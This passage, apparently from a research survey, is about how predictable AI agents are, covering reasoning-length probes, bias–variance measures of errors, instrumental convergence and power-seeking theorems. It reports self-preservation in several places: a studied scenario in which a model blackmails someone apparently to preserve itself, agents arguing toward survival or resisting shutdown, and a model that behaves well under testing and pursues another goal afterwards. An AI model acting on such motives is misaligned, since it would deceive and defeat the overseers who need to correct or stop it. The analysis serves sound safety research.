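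At a given setting, agents tend to think longer about harder problems. One measure of difficulty is how long people take. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites earlier work in which the length of models' reasoning correlated with human response times across seven kinds of task, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.89. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing the reasoning budget of two GPT-OSS models didn't change how closely their effort matched people's. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match between models' reasoning tokens and human response times on tasks with invented words.

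*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compares how long people and models persist when they fail. On 400 visual puzzles, the length of models' reasoning correlated weakly with the time people took (0.16 to 0.30). Models typically reasoned about 2.2 times as long when their answer was wrong as when it was right. But people's successful attempts at a puzzle lasted about 27 per cent longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle. Some people gave up early, after making few changes to the grid.

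The ideal agent above also makes more mistakes in long runs, so long failures alone don't show that a model controls its reasoning badly. But on a relational reasoning task, Wang found more repeated phrases in failed reasoning than in successful reasoning of similar length, which suggests that some of the extra work was useless. Each model attempted each problem only once, so the study didn't measure how a model's reasoning length varies across attempts at the same problem.

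Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, measured this variation while trying to predict the length of answers before models wrote them. They used linear probes, simple formulas that take a weighted sum of the numbers inside a model as it processes text. They fitted the probes to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on up to seven sets of questions. For Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems, the average error in tokens was as follows:

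| Forecast from the question alone | Average error |
|---|---|
| The same length for every answer | 58.7 |
| Length and wording of the question | 50.5 |
| Probe of the model's internal state | 42.3 |

When Merzouk and colleagues had the model answer each question ten times, the length of an answer typically differed from the median for that question by 30 tokens. Even the best possible forecast from the question alone would therefore be off by about 30 tokens. This remaining error depends on what happens after the model starts writing, as it does for an agent whose stopping point depends on its results.

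An observer can improve her forecast by updating it during the run. A second probe, which Merzouk and colleagues read after every token, had an average error of 36.6 tokens on the same mathematics problems, compared with 44.0 for counting down from the original forecast. In another model, Qwen3-4B, the forecast of the remaining length rose by about 73 tokens on average when the model wrote "Wait", a word that often introduces a correction, but fell by 0.7 at comparable points elsewhere. The probe may have reacted to the word itself, though, rather than to a sign that the model was about to do more work.

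These were mostly short answers. Merzouk and colleagues stopped generation at 1,024 tokens and excluded unfinished answers, which removed about a third of Llama's answers to the questions that needed the longest reasoning. Longer reasoning may be harder to forecast. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used probes to estimate which tenth of its reasoning a model had reached, and found that the signal weakened in longer runs.

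Forecasting what the model will write is harder than forecasting how much. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested whether a model's internal state at one token could be used to predict any of the next eight. That state generally revealed little about the reasoning that followed, except in tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern. A forecast of length may succeed without any insight into the reasoning. For example, a model may check whether a string has an even number of 1s by going through it symbol by symbol, so the length of its reasoning depends mainly on the length of the string.

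One can also try to predict whether more reasoning would help. *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used the internal states of a small reasoning model to predict its chance of answering correctly with different token budgets. The best predictions came from the middle of the network and had a correlation of 0.742 with the actual results. Such predictions are useful for dividing a budget among many questions, but the prediction for any one question can still be well off.

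### Models trained to ration their reasoning

In 2024, researchers tried to build the value of computation directly into a language model's training. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, gave each piece of reasoning the reward

log *P*(answer given question and reasoning) − log *P*(answer given question) − *γ* × number of tokens,

where *P* is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer and *γ* sets the price of a token. Reasoning therefore earned a high reward only if it made the correct answer much more likely without taking too many tokens. De Sabbata and colleagues had the model produce four pieces of reasoning for each question, kept those with above-average rewards, and trained the model on them. They repeated this five times.

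Llama-3.1-8B then used an average of 146 tokens per answer, compared with 215 after training with an earlier method that rewarded only correct answers. Its accuracy was about the same, at 63.5 per cent compared with 61.9 per cent under the earlier method. The models also reasoned less on questions they could already answer directly. But the reward applied to a whole piece of reasoning after the model had finished it. The model learned habits that had been rewarded in the past, and didn't have to calculate the value of its next step.

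Later researchers trained models to choose in advance how much to reason. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a small model to begin each response with a token that selects no, short or long reasoning. The model was more accurate when it chose no or short reasoning than when it chose long reasoning, which suggests that it had learned to save long reasoning for harder problems. An observer who reads the first token knows roughly how much reasoning will follow, but not what it will contain.

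*ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trained models to predict how much reasoning a problem would need and to skip problems that weren't worth attempting. When several problems shared a strict limit on total reasoning, this training improved mathematics scores by up to 417 per cent over the best comparable method. *When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained models to decide whether to reason and how much. Its reward for brevity applied only to correct answers and depended on how difficult the problem was for a reference model and how much computation it took.

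Other methods decide during the run when to stop. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) lists signals they use, including the model's confidence, its internal states and trial answers. These methods can respond to an unexpected result, which a decision made beforehand can't, but they also make the length of the reasoning harder to forecast from the question alone.

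### Stopping too late or too early

*ThinkBrake* (2025) measured the effects of overthinking in language models by forcing them to stop and answer after each sentence of their reasoning. Stopping at the best point would have cut reasoning tokens by 54 per cent on mathematics and 89 per cent on tasks using software tools, while improving accuracy by 8 per cent. On AIME problems, it would have turned 61 per cent of failures into correct answers. But choosing the best point required knowing the correct answer, so these figures are upper limits on what better stopping could achieve.

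Models can also abandon a promising idea too soon. *SmartSwitch* (2025) found that this happened more often on harder problems, and more often in wrong answers than in right ones. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models used 225 per cent more tokens in wrong answers than in right ones and switched between ideas 418 per cent more often. A long run may therefore contain many short attempts, so its total length doesn't show whether the model pursued any idea far enough.

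In Fan and colleagues' shared-budget exams, models mostly worked through questions in order, and they were also far from ideal in how they divided their tokens among questions. Fan and colleagues estimated which questions offered each model the most points per token, based on how it did on each question alone. In ten-question exams, the questions that models worked on matched this list no better than chance. The models used about a third of their reasoning tokens on questions they had failed even when given up to 40,960 tokens for each one alone. When the hardest questions came first and were worth the fewest points, the two strongest models scored 16 to 19 points lower on average than when the easy, valuable questions came first.

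Training a model to reason less doesn't necessarily correct such habits. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) tested models for both needless and insufficient reasoning, and found that methods for reducing needless reasoning often made the other problem worse.

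## Whether longer reasoning makes the outcome more or less predictable

Whether longer reasoning makes a model's results easier to predict depends on what makes the reasoning long. Researchers can test this by giving a model the same task many times. Longer reasoning might make results more predictable because reasoning models usually score higher when they have more room to reason, and an observer with Vingean uncertainty becomes surer of the outcome as she comes to think the agent more capable.

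### Three reasons for surprise

An agent may surprise an observer because it acts partly at random. A language model usually samples each token from a set of likely ones, so it can give different answers to the same question. An agent may also make a good choice that the observer hadn't thought of, as Deep Blue surprised its programmers. Or the observer may be wrong about the agent's goal.

Repeated runs help her tell these explanations apart. If the results differ from run to run, chance is probably involved. If the steps look strange but the result is the one she expected, the agent probably found something she missed. If the same unexpected result keeps coming back, she may have the goal wrong. But an agent that lacks some ability can also fail the same way every time, so a consistent failure doesn't prove that it had a different goal.

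### The hot mess conjecture

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suggested that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, meaning that their behaviour fits the pursuit of one consistent set of goals less well. He called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. If he is right, greater intelligence makes an agent's goal a worse guide to what it will bring about, which is the opposite of the assumption behind Vingean uncertainty.

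Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea by surveying acquaintances who worked in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed a total of 60 AI models, organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked the whole list by intelligence and six others ranked it by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models, those that ranked higher for intelligence ranked lower for coherence. The rankers largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. He presented the survey only as a pilot.

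The survey can't separate random behaviour from competent behaviour that people don't understand. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone and seem less so only because people understand fewer of its actions. He also acknowledged that an agent could become more effective even as it became less coherent. If its abilities grow tenfold while the share of them it applies coherently falls by half, it still becomes five times as effective.

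A commenter on LessWrong added that the question put to the rankers conflated having a single clear goal with not undermining oneself. A thermostat comes closer than Google to having a single clear goal, but a company can pursue many goals without undermining itself. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* rejects the contrast between coherent agents and hot messes as a guide to danger, and proposes asking instead how much influence a system has on its surroundings.

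### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the team. They gave models the same tasks repeatedly and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how much individual answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and it approaches 1 when almost all the error comes from differences between runs. For a set of questions, it is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors.

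In the coding tasks, each piece of code either passes or fails a test. If a model passes a test with probability *p*, its error is 1 − *p*, its squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so on a single test it equals the pass rate, *p*. A model that passes 90 per cent of the time therefore has a higher error-incoherence (0.9) than one that passes 10 per cent of the time (0.1). For a set of equally weighted tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would become a pass if the model tried again.

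Two models can have the same average pass rate but very different error-incoherence. Suppose one model always passes the first of two tests and never passes the second, while another passes each test half the time. Both have an average pass rate of one half, but error-incoherence is 0 for the first model and 0.5 for the second.

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version of the split based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A version based on squared differences gave similar results.

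They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and collected at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), 500 software problems (SWE-bench Verified) and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its objectives. On the science and knowledge questions, they also varied the sample questions placed before the test question, using ten sets with three answers for each. Some of the variation they measured there may therefore come from the different prompts rather than from chance.

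### What happened in longer runs

Hägele and colleagues first sorted questions by how long the models reasoned about them on average. On every kind of task, errors were more incoherent where reasoning was longer or the agent took more actions. A commenter objected that this is obvious because harder questions produce more mistakes, but mistakes can become more frequent without becoming more incoherent. On a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence falls as the model fails more often, and reaches 0 when the model always fails.

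They then compared long and short attempts at the same question, which controls for the question's difficulty. They split the answers to each science question at the median amount of reasoning, and the attempts at each software problem at the median number of actions. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

This result is evidence against the simple claim that more reasoning makes the outcome more certain. The groups differ in the same way as the two models in the example above. An observer who knows only the average pass rate can forecast both models equally well. But an observer who has seen each model's past results on both tests can predict exactly what the first will do, and can only guess about the second.

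The extra reasoning may not have caused the inconsistency. Nobody assigned the models to reason longer on those attempts, so they may have done so because they were already undecided. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) supports this explanation. When the model gpt-oss-20b worked on a mathematics problem, its median reasoning was 252 tokens long if it went straight to its final answer and over 1,000 if it considered more than six provisional answers first.

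Hägele and colleagues also tested the effect of raising the models' reasoning budgets. Accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This drop was much smaller than the rise in incoherence associated with unusually long attempts. It is hard to explain because the companies haven't published how their budgets work, but Hägele and colleagues suspect that models with larger budgets correct more of their own mistakes.

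Combining answers helped more reliably. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, up to the 32 they tried, and the bias stayed the same. If bias and variance each make up half of the error, for example, averaging four answers lowers error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. Averaging is impractical for many agents, because they can't undo an action such as sending an email and try again.

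### Larger models

Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on both easy and hard questions, and their errors on easy general-knowledge questions were less incoherent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with model size, but the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the same questions, but Llama 3 models did not show the rise. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

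Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that takes small steps towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger models finished closer to the lowest point, but bias fell faster with size than variance did. The models didn't choose tokens at random, so the variance came from differences in where they finished after starting from 4,096 different points. It therefore measures how unevenly a model performed across starting points, not how much identical runs differed.

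A rise in variance's share of the error doesn't make the outcome less predictable if the total error is falling. Suppose a better model raises the pass rate on a test from 50 to 90 per cent. Its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but its variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09. An observer who predicts a pass will be right nine times in ten, up from half the time. Vingean uncertainty is about how well she can make that forecast, while error-incoherence describes the failures that remain.

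### The dispute over what the results mean

The LessWrong essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects to the word "incoherent" because a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, although it hardly ever errs. The essay's author saw no reason to rule out such a model pursuing a harmful goal. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would still be a better position to be in, because any goal the model hadn't learned in training would probably differ from one run to the next. One of his co-authors conceded that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". The paper now uses "error-incoherence".

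The essay also says that in most of the experiments, larger models were no less coherent than smaller ones. Sohl-Dickstein answered that intelligence and incoherence rose together in two of the three settings that the paper highlights. But those two are his survey of opinions and the bowl experiment, and neither tested ordinary language models on ordinary tasks. He accepted that the evidence on size is mixed. Neither side disputes that incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning.

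They disagree more deeply about deception. Bias exists only relative to a target, such as the correct answer to a question. The essay's author worried about a model that behaves well during tests and pursues a different goal afterwards, because it would show little error of either kind while being measured. Sohl-Dickstein said that such a model's failures would count as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its makers didn't want. He is right about the definition, but researchers would see that bias only if they tested the model in a situation where it misbehaved. They can therefore learn a good deal about random variation from the measurements, but very little about whether an observer is wrong about the model's goal.

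Another commenter noted that varying one's behaviour can be the best strategy. A good player of rock, paper, scissors chooses at random, because an opponent could exploit any pattern. This would be a problem for games, negotiation or creative writing, but it isn't for exam questions with one correct answer.

Hägele and colleagues did this work in the summer of 2025. Companies have since released much stronger models, and nobody seems to have published the same measurements on them. A commenter found it odd to expect growing incoherence when the industry is working so hard on models that can carry out long tasks. Sohl-Dickstein replied that companies are trying to reduce the total error, not to change how it divides into bias and variance. Newer models may therefore succeed at tasks that older ones failed at, but still fail inconsistently at tasks that remain too hard.

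### Following the answer through a single run

An observer can also ask whether the answer becomes more predictable during a single run. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) stopped models at several points in their reasoning and generated many continuations from each point. The share of continuations that end in each answer estimates how likely the model is to give it at that point. In one run, 12 was the most likely answer at first, but 18 later overtook it.

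On average, the observer's uncertainty about the answer can't grow as she reads more of the reasoning, for the same reason that the chess player couldn't expect her estimates to rise. It may still grow in a particular run, when later reasoning casts doubt on an answer the model had nearly settled on. The rule about averages holds for bad reasoning too. If a model chose its answer by a coin toss halfway through, the answer would also be easy to predict after the toss.

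How early a model settles on an answer is more informative. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tested sixteen openly available models on four sets of questions. In some correct runs the model favoured the right answer throughout, while in others it found that answer late, or dropped it and returned to it. About two thirds of the variance in the number of answers in contention was between runs of the same model on the same set, though not all of those runs were on the same question. Among models tested on the same set, the more accurate ones had fewer answers in contention and settled on one earlier. That fits Vingean uncertainty better than the results on unusually long attempts do.

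The steps of the reasoning can be partly predictable too, even when the wording isn't. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a scenario in which a model can blackmail someone, apparently to preserve itself. They took runs that ended in blackmail, removed one sentence at a time and had the model continue 100 times from that point. Statements about self-preservation were easy to get rid of and had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences that set out a plan tended to reappear in other words, and removing them completely had a larger effect. *Thought Anchors* (2025) similarly found that sentences about planning or uncertainty affected the final answer more than sentences that carried out calculations.

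An observer who can't predict the next sentence may therefore still predict that the model will return to a certain plan. But Macar and colleagues had chosen the runs here already knowing their outcome.

### Repeating whole agent runs

Agents that use software tools leave a record of actions as well as text. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of consistency between runs: whether the agent succeeds each time, takes a similar path, and uses similar resources. An agent can be consistent in one way but not the others. It can also be consistently wrong, as *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out.

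Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and arranging a meeting with its sender. The tools always gave the same response to the same request, so any differences came from the models. On scales where 1 means identical, the results were:

| What Yagubyan compared | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|
| Which tools the agent used, and in what order | 0.87 |
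| The details it entered into them | 0.69 |
| The final message, word for word | under 0.05 |

The agents completed 77 per cent of the runs correctly. Differences in the details had no clear connection with success, since an agent can search for "Alice" or "alice" and find the same person. Differences in the choice or order of tools were more closely linked to failure. Where the sequence of tools was most consistent, 90 per cent of runs were correct, compared with 61 per cent elsewhere. Most of these tasks needed only a few steps, and the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old.

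Counting different actions as inconsistency can also penalise an agent for finding another good method. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) therefore has a separate language model read two complete runs and judge whether they reached the same outcome. This comes closer to testing a prediction about the outcome, but it relies on the second model's judgement.

On longer tasks, a small difference can decide the result. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that repeated runs of coding agents usually diverged within the first few tokens. In one pair of runs, a slight difference in the reasoning at the 94th token led the agent to edit the wrong place in one run and find the fault in the other. Always choosing the most likely token delayed the divergence, but it can't guarantee identical runs, because a website or another tool may respond differently the second time.

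Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, asked whether an observer could tell successful runs from failures by the path the agent took. They ran three models 50 times on each task in customer service, software tools and medical diagnosis, and kept only tasks on which a model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. They trained simple statistical methods on some runs of each task and used them to score the rest. Given one success and one failure, the best method gave the success the higher score between 77 and 95 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the kind of task. The methods used only the agents' actions and the responses to them, and adding the models' reasoning didn't help.

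The observer in this study couldn't tell from the task alone whether the agent would succeed, but she often could once the agent had started. Gill and colleagues used a more elaborate version of the method to stop training runs early when the result already seemed clear. On customer-service tasks this cut computation by up to 47 per cent, and the trained model did about as well. The method needs a few earlier runs of the same task with known results, so it can't forecast an agent's first attempt at a task.

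## What can be predicted from an agent's goals, and when this fails

When an agent attempts a task for the first time, an observer has no earlier runs to learn from, but she may know what the agent wants or what it can't do. Each kind of knowledge supports a different prediction.

| What the observer knows | What she can predict | How she can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's goal and its ability | The outcome will do well by that goal | She is mistaken about the goal, or the task is beyond the agent |
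| Only that the agent is capable and has some goal | It will probably seek things that help with many goals | Its goal is unusual, or those things cost too much to get |
| The laws that govern the domain | Certain outcomes won't happen, whatever the goal | She doesn't know all the laws |

An instrumental goal is something, such as energy or information, that an agent seeks because it helps with many different final goals. An exclusion is a prediction that something won't happen, regardless of what the agent wants.

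### From a known goal to an outcome

The passenger on the way to the airport relied on her friend's goal, planning and knowledge of the city. Longer forecasts also require that the goal stay the same until the agent achieves it, and that it determine the feature of the outcome that the observer wants to predict. Suppose a program plans the shortest delivery route it can find through a thousand towns. The observer can predict that the route will be short, but not whether it will go straight from Leeds to York, because the goal ranks routes only by length.

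In a 1998 reply that Yampolskiy quotes at length, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued from the goals of superhuman minds against Vinge's claim that nobody could see past their arrival. Bostrom argued that people would create these minds and could therefore influence what they valued. A superintelligence would be very capable of making the world fit its values, so forecasters could begin by asking what its creators were likely to want. He suggested that there might be only a few plausible answers, each leading to a different end state. He also noted that if nobody could foresee anything, nobody would have a reason to try to make things go well.

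This replaces a question about superhuman minds with one about people, which is easier but still hard. It also assumes that the creators succeed in giving the machine their values. And Bostrom conceded that someone who knew what the machine valued might be unable to work out what would maximise it. Logical uncertainty can therefore make outcomes, as well as moves, hard to predict. For example, if a superintelligence wanted as much pleasure in the universe as possible, an observer could predict a great deal of pleasure without knowing what the universe would look like.

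### Ruling outcomes out

The physicist Michael Nielsen also replied to Vinge in 1998. He took "unknowable" to mean unpredictable, and said that an event is at least partly predictable if there is reason to think some outcomes are more likely than others. Forecasters could start by excluding whatever the laws of physics forbid. Special relativity, for example, makes it very unlikely that any machine will ever send a signal faster than light.

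Nielsen's best example comes from quantum mechanics. In 1982 two groups of researchers proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only principles that physicists had known since the 1920s. Without any new observations, they found a limit on every future machine, however intelligent its designer.

Vinge had once suggested that after the singularity people might attain any goal they could state and objectively check. In his response, he accepted that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that would remain out of reach, though he still expected some extreme successes.

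Claims about what an agent can't do need careful wording. Yampolskiy quotes the claim that even an arbitrarily smart agent shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents. This is much safer than claiming that nobody can turn lead into gold, since particle accelerators can do it in tiny amounts. A nineteenth-century chemist who made the broader claim would have had excellent chemical evidence for it but wouldn't have known that nuclear reactions existed.

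An observer can confidently rule out outcomes only where she knows all the relevant rules. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* similarly argues that people who don't know all the rules of a domain can't readily set a low limit on how well an agent might do there. Human psychology is one such domain. People keep discovering surprising ways to influence each other, so it would be rash to rule out that a clever agent could persuade a particular person to do a particular thing.

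Exclusions don't depend on the agent's goal, its skill or how it reasons, but they usually leave a vast number of outcomes open. For example, knowing that a machine won't exceed the speed of light barely narrows down where it will go.

### When the goal is unknown

Arbital's discussion of Vingean uncertainty describes people finding a giant alien machine whose purpose they don't know. If they saw metal pipes, they could guess that something needed a hard material that would keep its shape. If they saw superconducting cables, they could guess that the machine moved electrical energy efficiently. They could still conclude that an intelligent designer had built the machine for some purpose.

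This inference starts from a finished machine, but a forecaster has to reason in the other direction, from the existence of a capable agent to what it will want. The best-known version of this idea is the instrumental convergence thesis in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that some things would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

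An agent with a goal that extends into the future usually has a reason to survive, because it can do more for that goal if it still exists. This is true even if it doesn't value its own existence or fear death. Bostrom compares such motives to people's reasons for filling in tax returns. Hardly anyone has a drive to do so, but most people's plans would suffer if they didn't, so we can predict that they will file without knowing their ambitions.

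Bostrom adds that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help it, so these predictions should become more useful as agents become more capable. This resembles Vingean uncertainty, but the observer doesn't need to know the agent's final goal.

However, the agent must at least be able to find the strategy. Arbital points out that a program won't protect itself from being switched off unless it knows that it runs on a computer, that the computer has an off switch, and that being switched off would hinder its goal. The agent must also choose its actions by their consequences across different subjects. A chess program searches only over chess moves, so it can't resist being switched off, even if resisting would help it win.

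The details of an instrumental goal may also depend on the kind of agent pursuing it. Bostrom observes that software can copy itself, so a program might not try to preserve any particular copy, as long as some copy continues to pursue its goal. An observer who expected it to guard its own hardware would then be wrong, even though the program would still try to ensure that some copy survived.

### Counting goals

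In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this argument. They studied agents that move between a finite number of states. A goal assigns a reward to each state. The agents know how their environment works and pursue their goals optimally. In the simplest case, they care only about their average reward over unlimited time.

Suppose such an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it reaches state A and stays there permanently. If it goes right, it reaches a junction and can settle in either B or C. One can assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three states in six ways:

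- A gets the highest reward in two of them, so the agent should go left.
- B or C gets the highest reward in the other four, so the agent should go right.

The agent therefore goes right under two thirds of these goals. If A is being switched off, and B and C are different ways of continuing to run, most of the goals are better served by staying on.

The proof pairs each goal that favours left with one that favours right. If left is strictly better under a goal, swapping the rewards of A and B puts the highest reward in B, which makes right strictly better. No two goals that favour left have the same partner, so they can't outnumber the goals that favour right. Turner and colleagues generalised this argument to any environment where one side contains a copy of the options on the other. They use "most" goals to mean at least half of the rearrangements of any given list of rewards, not counting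 those that make the two moves equally good.

The theorem also applies to more complicated environments. Suppose moving left in Pac-Man means immediate death, while moving elsewhere keeps thousands of final situations within reach. If the rules stay the same but arbitrary rewards replace the scoring, staying alive serves most of the resulting goals better than dying.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the best reward it could obtain from there, averaged over many goals. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, its power is 1/2 in state A and 2/3 at the junction. In the earlier model, these were the average rewards from a single option and from the better of two.

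Perfect agents don't necessarily seek power. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the move that leads to more power is best for only a third of goals. That move leads to a place from which the agent can reach three final states, so its power there is 3/4. The other move leads to a place from which it can reach only two of them, so its power there is 2/3. For the remaining goals, the agent wants one of the two states that both moves lead to, and the first move takes longer to get there.

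### What the theorem predicts

The theorem predicts a tendency across goals. Each agent has only one goal, so the theorem doesn't establish that any particular agent will go right. An observer can assign a probability of 2/3 to "right" only if she thinks the six arrangements are equally likely.

She will often have reason to think some arrangements more likely than others. Suppose she is 80 per cent sure that the designers made the agent rank A highest, and considers every arrangement equally likely if they failed. She should then expect it to go left with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 1/3, or about 87 per cent. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good goals, but suspect that goals that avoid harmful power-seeking may be hard to specify.

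The theorem also doesn't show which method the agent will use. An agent that tends to avoid ending up in a given state may still pass through it on the way to another. Someone who correctly predicts that an agent will seek energy still doesn't know whether it will build a dam, buy electricity or invent something new. Vinge's Principle applies to how an agent pursues its instrumental goals as well as its final ones.

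Real agents also don't know all their options. Turner and colleagues observe that a reader could choose the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the reader has the power to win. They describe a place with three exits, two of which the agent could find only by choosing the one right action from an astronomically large number. A perfect agent would have more power there than at a place with two obvious exits, but an agent that had found only one of the three would have less. An observer who wants to predict which place an agent will prefer therefore needs to know which options the agent is likely to find by reasoning.

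Turner and colleagues warn that their results don't prove that superintelligent machines will seek power. The theorems assume perfect agents in environments they can fully observe, and trained programs are rarely perfect. Yampolskiy goes much further, calling instrumental goals universal and expecting all sufficiently intelligent agents to converge on them, but even in the example above, a third of the goals favour going left.

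### Gallow's criticism

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts that resources or power might be valuable to have but denies that this means an agent will pursue them. He would find a billion pounds useful, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire because it would take too long and he would probably fail. Similarly, an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop advanced technology first, since that would delay the delivery.

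One might reply that acquiring resources would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is already assuming something about its desires. This is partly right, because how much an agent minds giving up an hour depends on its goal. But an agent that can earn a million pounds faster gives up less time whatever its goal.

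Gallow then asks what an agent would choose if its desires were random. He assumes that an observer expects it to like every possible world equally on average, considers deviations of any size equally likely in either direction, and learns nothing about its liking for one world from its liking for another. Under these assumptions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either action in any one-off choice between two, however the actions are described.

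The fork shows how this can be compatible with Turner and colleagues' theorem. Suppose an agent that goes right now reaches B or C by a coin toss instead of choosing between them. If A has a reward of 3, left is better. If A has a reward of 1, right is better. If A has a reward of 2, the coin toss also averages 2, so neither is better. Each direction is now better in two of the six arrangements, so the tendency to go right has disappeared. That tendency depended on the agent's later choice as well as on the number of states to the right.

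Gallow does find some biases. An agent with random desires is slightly more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. Suppose an agent has three actions, one with a certain outcome and two with two equally likely outcomes each, and that all five outcomes are different. If the observer's uncertainty about each desire follows the same normal distribution, the agent will choose the certain outcome about 37 per cent of the time and each of the other actions about 32 per cent of the time. Gallow also finds biases towards preserving one's desires and towards actions that allow more choices later.

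That last bias is consistent with the fork, where two of the agent's three possible plans begin by going right. But plans that seek power may also be less predictable, and agents with random desires tend to avoid leaving things to chance. Gallow says he has no idea which effect will be stronger in a particular decision. He concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's expectation of disaster.

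Turner and colleagues consider only goals about the states an agent visits, while Gallow also includes desires about how the agent gets there, such as a preference not to interrupt a calculation of pi to gather resources. If an observer spreads her probability evenly over every conceivable desire of this kind, she will find few actions much more likely than the others. If she expects the agent to care mainly about results, she has more reason to predict that it will keep its options open. The disagreement is therefore partly about which goals real agents are likely to have, which neither theorem can establish.

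One critic objected that none of Gallow's models contains an action like those on Bostrom's list. Gallow's result about pairs of actions doesn't depend on such a model, because it covers every one-off decision. But gathering resources is usually useful because of later decisions, and his conclusions about those cases are much less definite.

### Other objections to instrumental goals

Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal. It might mean making the goal more likely to be achieved, or fitting the goal in some other way. He says neither account can support the conclusions about danger that people draw from Bostrom's argument.

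Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, challenge one item on Bostrom's list, goal preservation. An agent acts irrationally if it has a goal and fails to take the necessary means to it. But an agent that has given up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't irrational in this way. They conclude that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

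One reply to *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* is that people may well build agents that judge the whole future by their present goals. Such an agent would count a change of goal as a loss when it considered making one. An observer could then predict that it would resist the change, but she would be relying on knowing how the agent evaluates the future, not just that it is rational.

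Bostrom had already listed exceptions to goal preservation. An agent might change its goals to convince others that it will keep a bargain, because someone else will reward the change, or because part of its goal takes too much storage to keep for the rare occasions when it matters. Goal preservation is therefore only a tendency, like the other instrumental goals on his list.

### Where knowledge of the goal comes from

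Bostrom distinguishes three ways to predict what a superintelligence will want. If its designers successfully give it a stable goal, an observer can start from that goal. If they make it by copying a person's brain, it may inherit that person's motives, though the copying or later improvements could corrupt them. An observer has to rely on instrumental goals only when neither applies.

Prediction is easiest when an agent's goal is written explicitly, as Deep Blue's was. Training provides weaker evidence of an agent's goal. Gallow notes that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than a random agent is, but several goals can earn the same rewards in training. If a robot learns to leave rooms in which a green lamp always hangs over the exit, it may have learned to seek exits or green lamps. Its trainers can't tell which until they test it in a room where the lamp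 and the exit are in different places.

An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal must infer it from what the agent does. Investigators often try this only after a surprising action, by going through records. An explanation that fits the records may still be wrong about the goal, because behaviour also depends on how the agent reasons.

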